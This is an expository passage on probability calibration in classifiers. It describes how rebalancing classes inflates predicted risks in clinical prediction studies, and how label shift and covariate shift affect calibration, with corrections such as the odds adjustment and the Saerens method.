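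Undersampling performed worst on a data set with 34 positives among 2,417 cases, where it raised ECE from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this to the small training sets, of about 50 cases, because a random balanced sample of the same size gave almost the same ECE, 0.397. But that sample was also half positive, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from that of balance. A model that learned only the base rate of the balanced data would give every case a score of about 0.5, although only 1.4 percent are positive. The changed base rate alone could therefore explain an error this large.

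### Evidence from medicine

Doctors often use fixed risk thresholds, which makes inflated scores dangerous. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022), van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues studied 3,369 premenopausal women with ovarian tumours, 20 percent of which were malignant. They trained logistic regressions on 2,695 of the women, with and without rebalancing the classes, and tested them on the other 674.

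The AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 in every case. The predicted risks were right on average without rebalancing, but rebalancing made the predicted odds of cancer 3.7 to 4.5 times too high, close to the factor of 4.2 expected from the share of malignant tumours in the training data. A woman with a true risk of 20 percent would get a score of about 0.5. A doctor who intends to refer women with a risk above 30 percent would refer those above about 9 percent.

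van den Goorbergh and colleagues measured the consequences by net benefit, which applies the expected-cost rule to a whole group of patients:

net benefit = (TP − FP × t / (1 − t)) / N.

TP is the number of ill patients treated, FP is the number of healthy patients treated, and N is the total number of patients. A doctor who treats everyone with a risk above 10 percent accepts up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so at t = 0.1 an unnecessary treatment counts one ninth as much as a necessary one. The models trained on rebalanced data had a negative net benefit at thresholds of 0.3 and above, so following them would have been worse than treating nobody, which has a net benefit of zero.

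At a cut-off of 0.5, the original model found only about 30 percent of the cancers and cleared 96 percent of the healthy women. After rebalancing, the models found 69 to 75 percent of the cancers and cleared 74 to 78 percent of the healthy women. But lowering the original model's cut-off to 0.192, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, gave similar results without distorting the probabilities.

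In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on ten clinical data sets covering 605,842 patients, mostly with models more complex than logistic regression. The table shows some of their results for tree-based models.

| Prediction and model | AUC, original | AUC, undersampled | Brier score, original | Brier score, undersampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
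| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.027 | 0.184 |
| Survival of sepsis, boosted trees | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.067 | 0.226 |
| Death within 48 hours in intensive care, boosted trees | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.034 | 0.155 |
| Low blood sugar in intensive care, random forest | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.016 | 0.118 |
| Diabetes in Pima women, CatBoost | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.156 | 0.174 |

Rebalancing clearly improved the ranking of only one model, the forest for low blood sugar. Across all data sets and models, AUC typically fell by 0.002 to 0.01, while the Brier score typically rose by 0.029 to 0.080, depending on the method of rebalancing. The damage was smallest for the Pima women, 35 percent of whom had diabetes, so balancing the classes changed the base rate least.

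Repeating positive cases harmed some tree models much less than undersampling did. It raised the random forest's Brier score only from 0.016 to 0.017. One possible reason is that copies of a case fall into the same leaf, and if a leaf holds only positives, the proportion of positives stays at 1 however many copies are added.

Training on the original data did not guarantee good probabilities either. A logistic regression for cardiovascular death had a Brier score of 0.201, worse than the score of about 0.03 from predicting the base rate for everyone. Andersen and colleagues advise training on the original data, checking calibration and moving the cut-off if more cases need to be found. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues point out that rebalancing and then recalibrating is worth the effort only if rebalancing improves the ranking.

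There is much less evidence of harm in systems that people use. The clinical studies evaluated predictions for past patients, and Zadrozny and Elkan calculated profits from past donations. Liu lists the lack of an analysis with real costs as a limitation. These studies show what harm following the scores would have done, but not how often organisations have lost money or doctors have treated patients wrongly because of them. Doctors may also overrule a score that looks implausible. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues accept this, but cite a 2020 study of liver cancer diagnosis as evidence that incorrect predictions lead to worse clinical decisions.

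### When the population changes

A classifier can also lose its calibration without any resampling when the cases it is used on differ from its training and calibration data. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* distinguishes two main kinds of change. In label shift, the base rate changes but the distribution of features within each class does not, as when an epidemic makes a disease more common without changing its symptoms. In covariate shift, the distribution of features changes but the true probability of each class given the features does not.

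Under label shift, the odds correction uses the new base rate. Suppose a classifier was calibrated when 5 percent of patients had a disease, and an epidemic raises this to 20 percent. The odds of disease rise by a factor of (0.20/0.80) / (0.05/0.95) = 4.75, so a patient with a score of 0.10 now has a 0.35 probability of having the disease.

Covariate shift can make calibrated scores wrong when cases with the same score have different true probabilities, a problem called grouping loss. It does no harm to scores that equal the true conditional probabilities. If a leaf holds equal numbers of cases with true probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, its frequency is 0.4. If 90 percent of the cases that reach it later have a true probability of 0.2, the frequency falls to 0.24, although no individual's probability has changed.

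The new cases often have no labels yet, so their base rate is unknown. Estimating it is called quantification. The study proves that quantification, calibration and predicting a classifier's accuracy on the new cases are equivalent, in the sense that a perfect method for one would solve the other two. Calibrated scores add up to the number of positives. A perfect quantifier, applied separately to each group of cases that share a score, would give the calibrated value for that score. Knowing the classifier's accuracy among the cases it labels positive and among those it labels negative would give the number of positives in each group.

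Saerens and colleagues published a method in 2002 that alternates between estimating the base rate and correcting the scores. It takes the average score as a first estimate of the new base rate, applies the odds correction, averages the corrected scores to get the next estimate, and repeats. For example, a classifier trained on balanced classes might give 80 percent of positives a score of 0.8 and the rest 0.2, and give 80 percent of negatives a score of 0.2 and the rest 0.8. If 90 percent of new cases are positive, the average score is 0.64. The next estimates are 0.73 and 0.78, and they continue to rise towards 0.9.

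The study tested this method on ten data sets, using samples of 250 cases in which the share of positives varied at random between 0 and 1. For a classifier with ten nearest neighbours, Platt scaling fitted to the old population left a root-mean-square gap of 0.23 between scores and observed frequencies. The method of Saerens and colleagues reduced the gap to 0.11. But the method depends on scores that were well calibrated for the old population. With naive Bayes on one data set, it left a gap of 0.59, compared with 0.34 for Platt scaling.

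The same method did poorly under covariate shift, where neural networks trained on reviews from one website classified reviews from another. In these tests, ordinary Platt scaling had a better average rank than four calibration methods designed for changing populations. The methods that best estimated the number of positives under one kind of shift tended to be among the worst under the other, so users need to know which kind they face before choosing a correction.

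Fresh labels from the new population make this choice unnecessary. In a small decision tree or rule list, recomputing each leaf's or rule's frequency from these labels estimates the current frequencies, whatever changed. With 200 new labels in a leaf, the usual approximate 95 percent margin of error, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / 200), is at most 0.07, compared with the more cautious 0.096 from Hoeffding's inequality. A sample of this size is enough to detect a rise from 0.10 to 0.35, but a rise from 0.10 to 0.15 could easily be missed.
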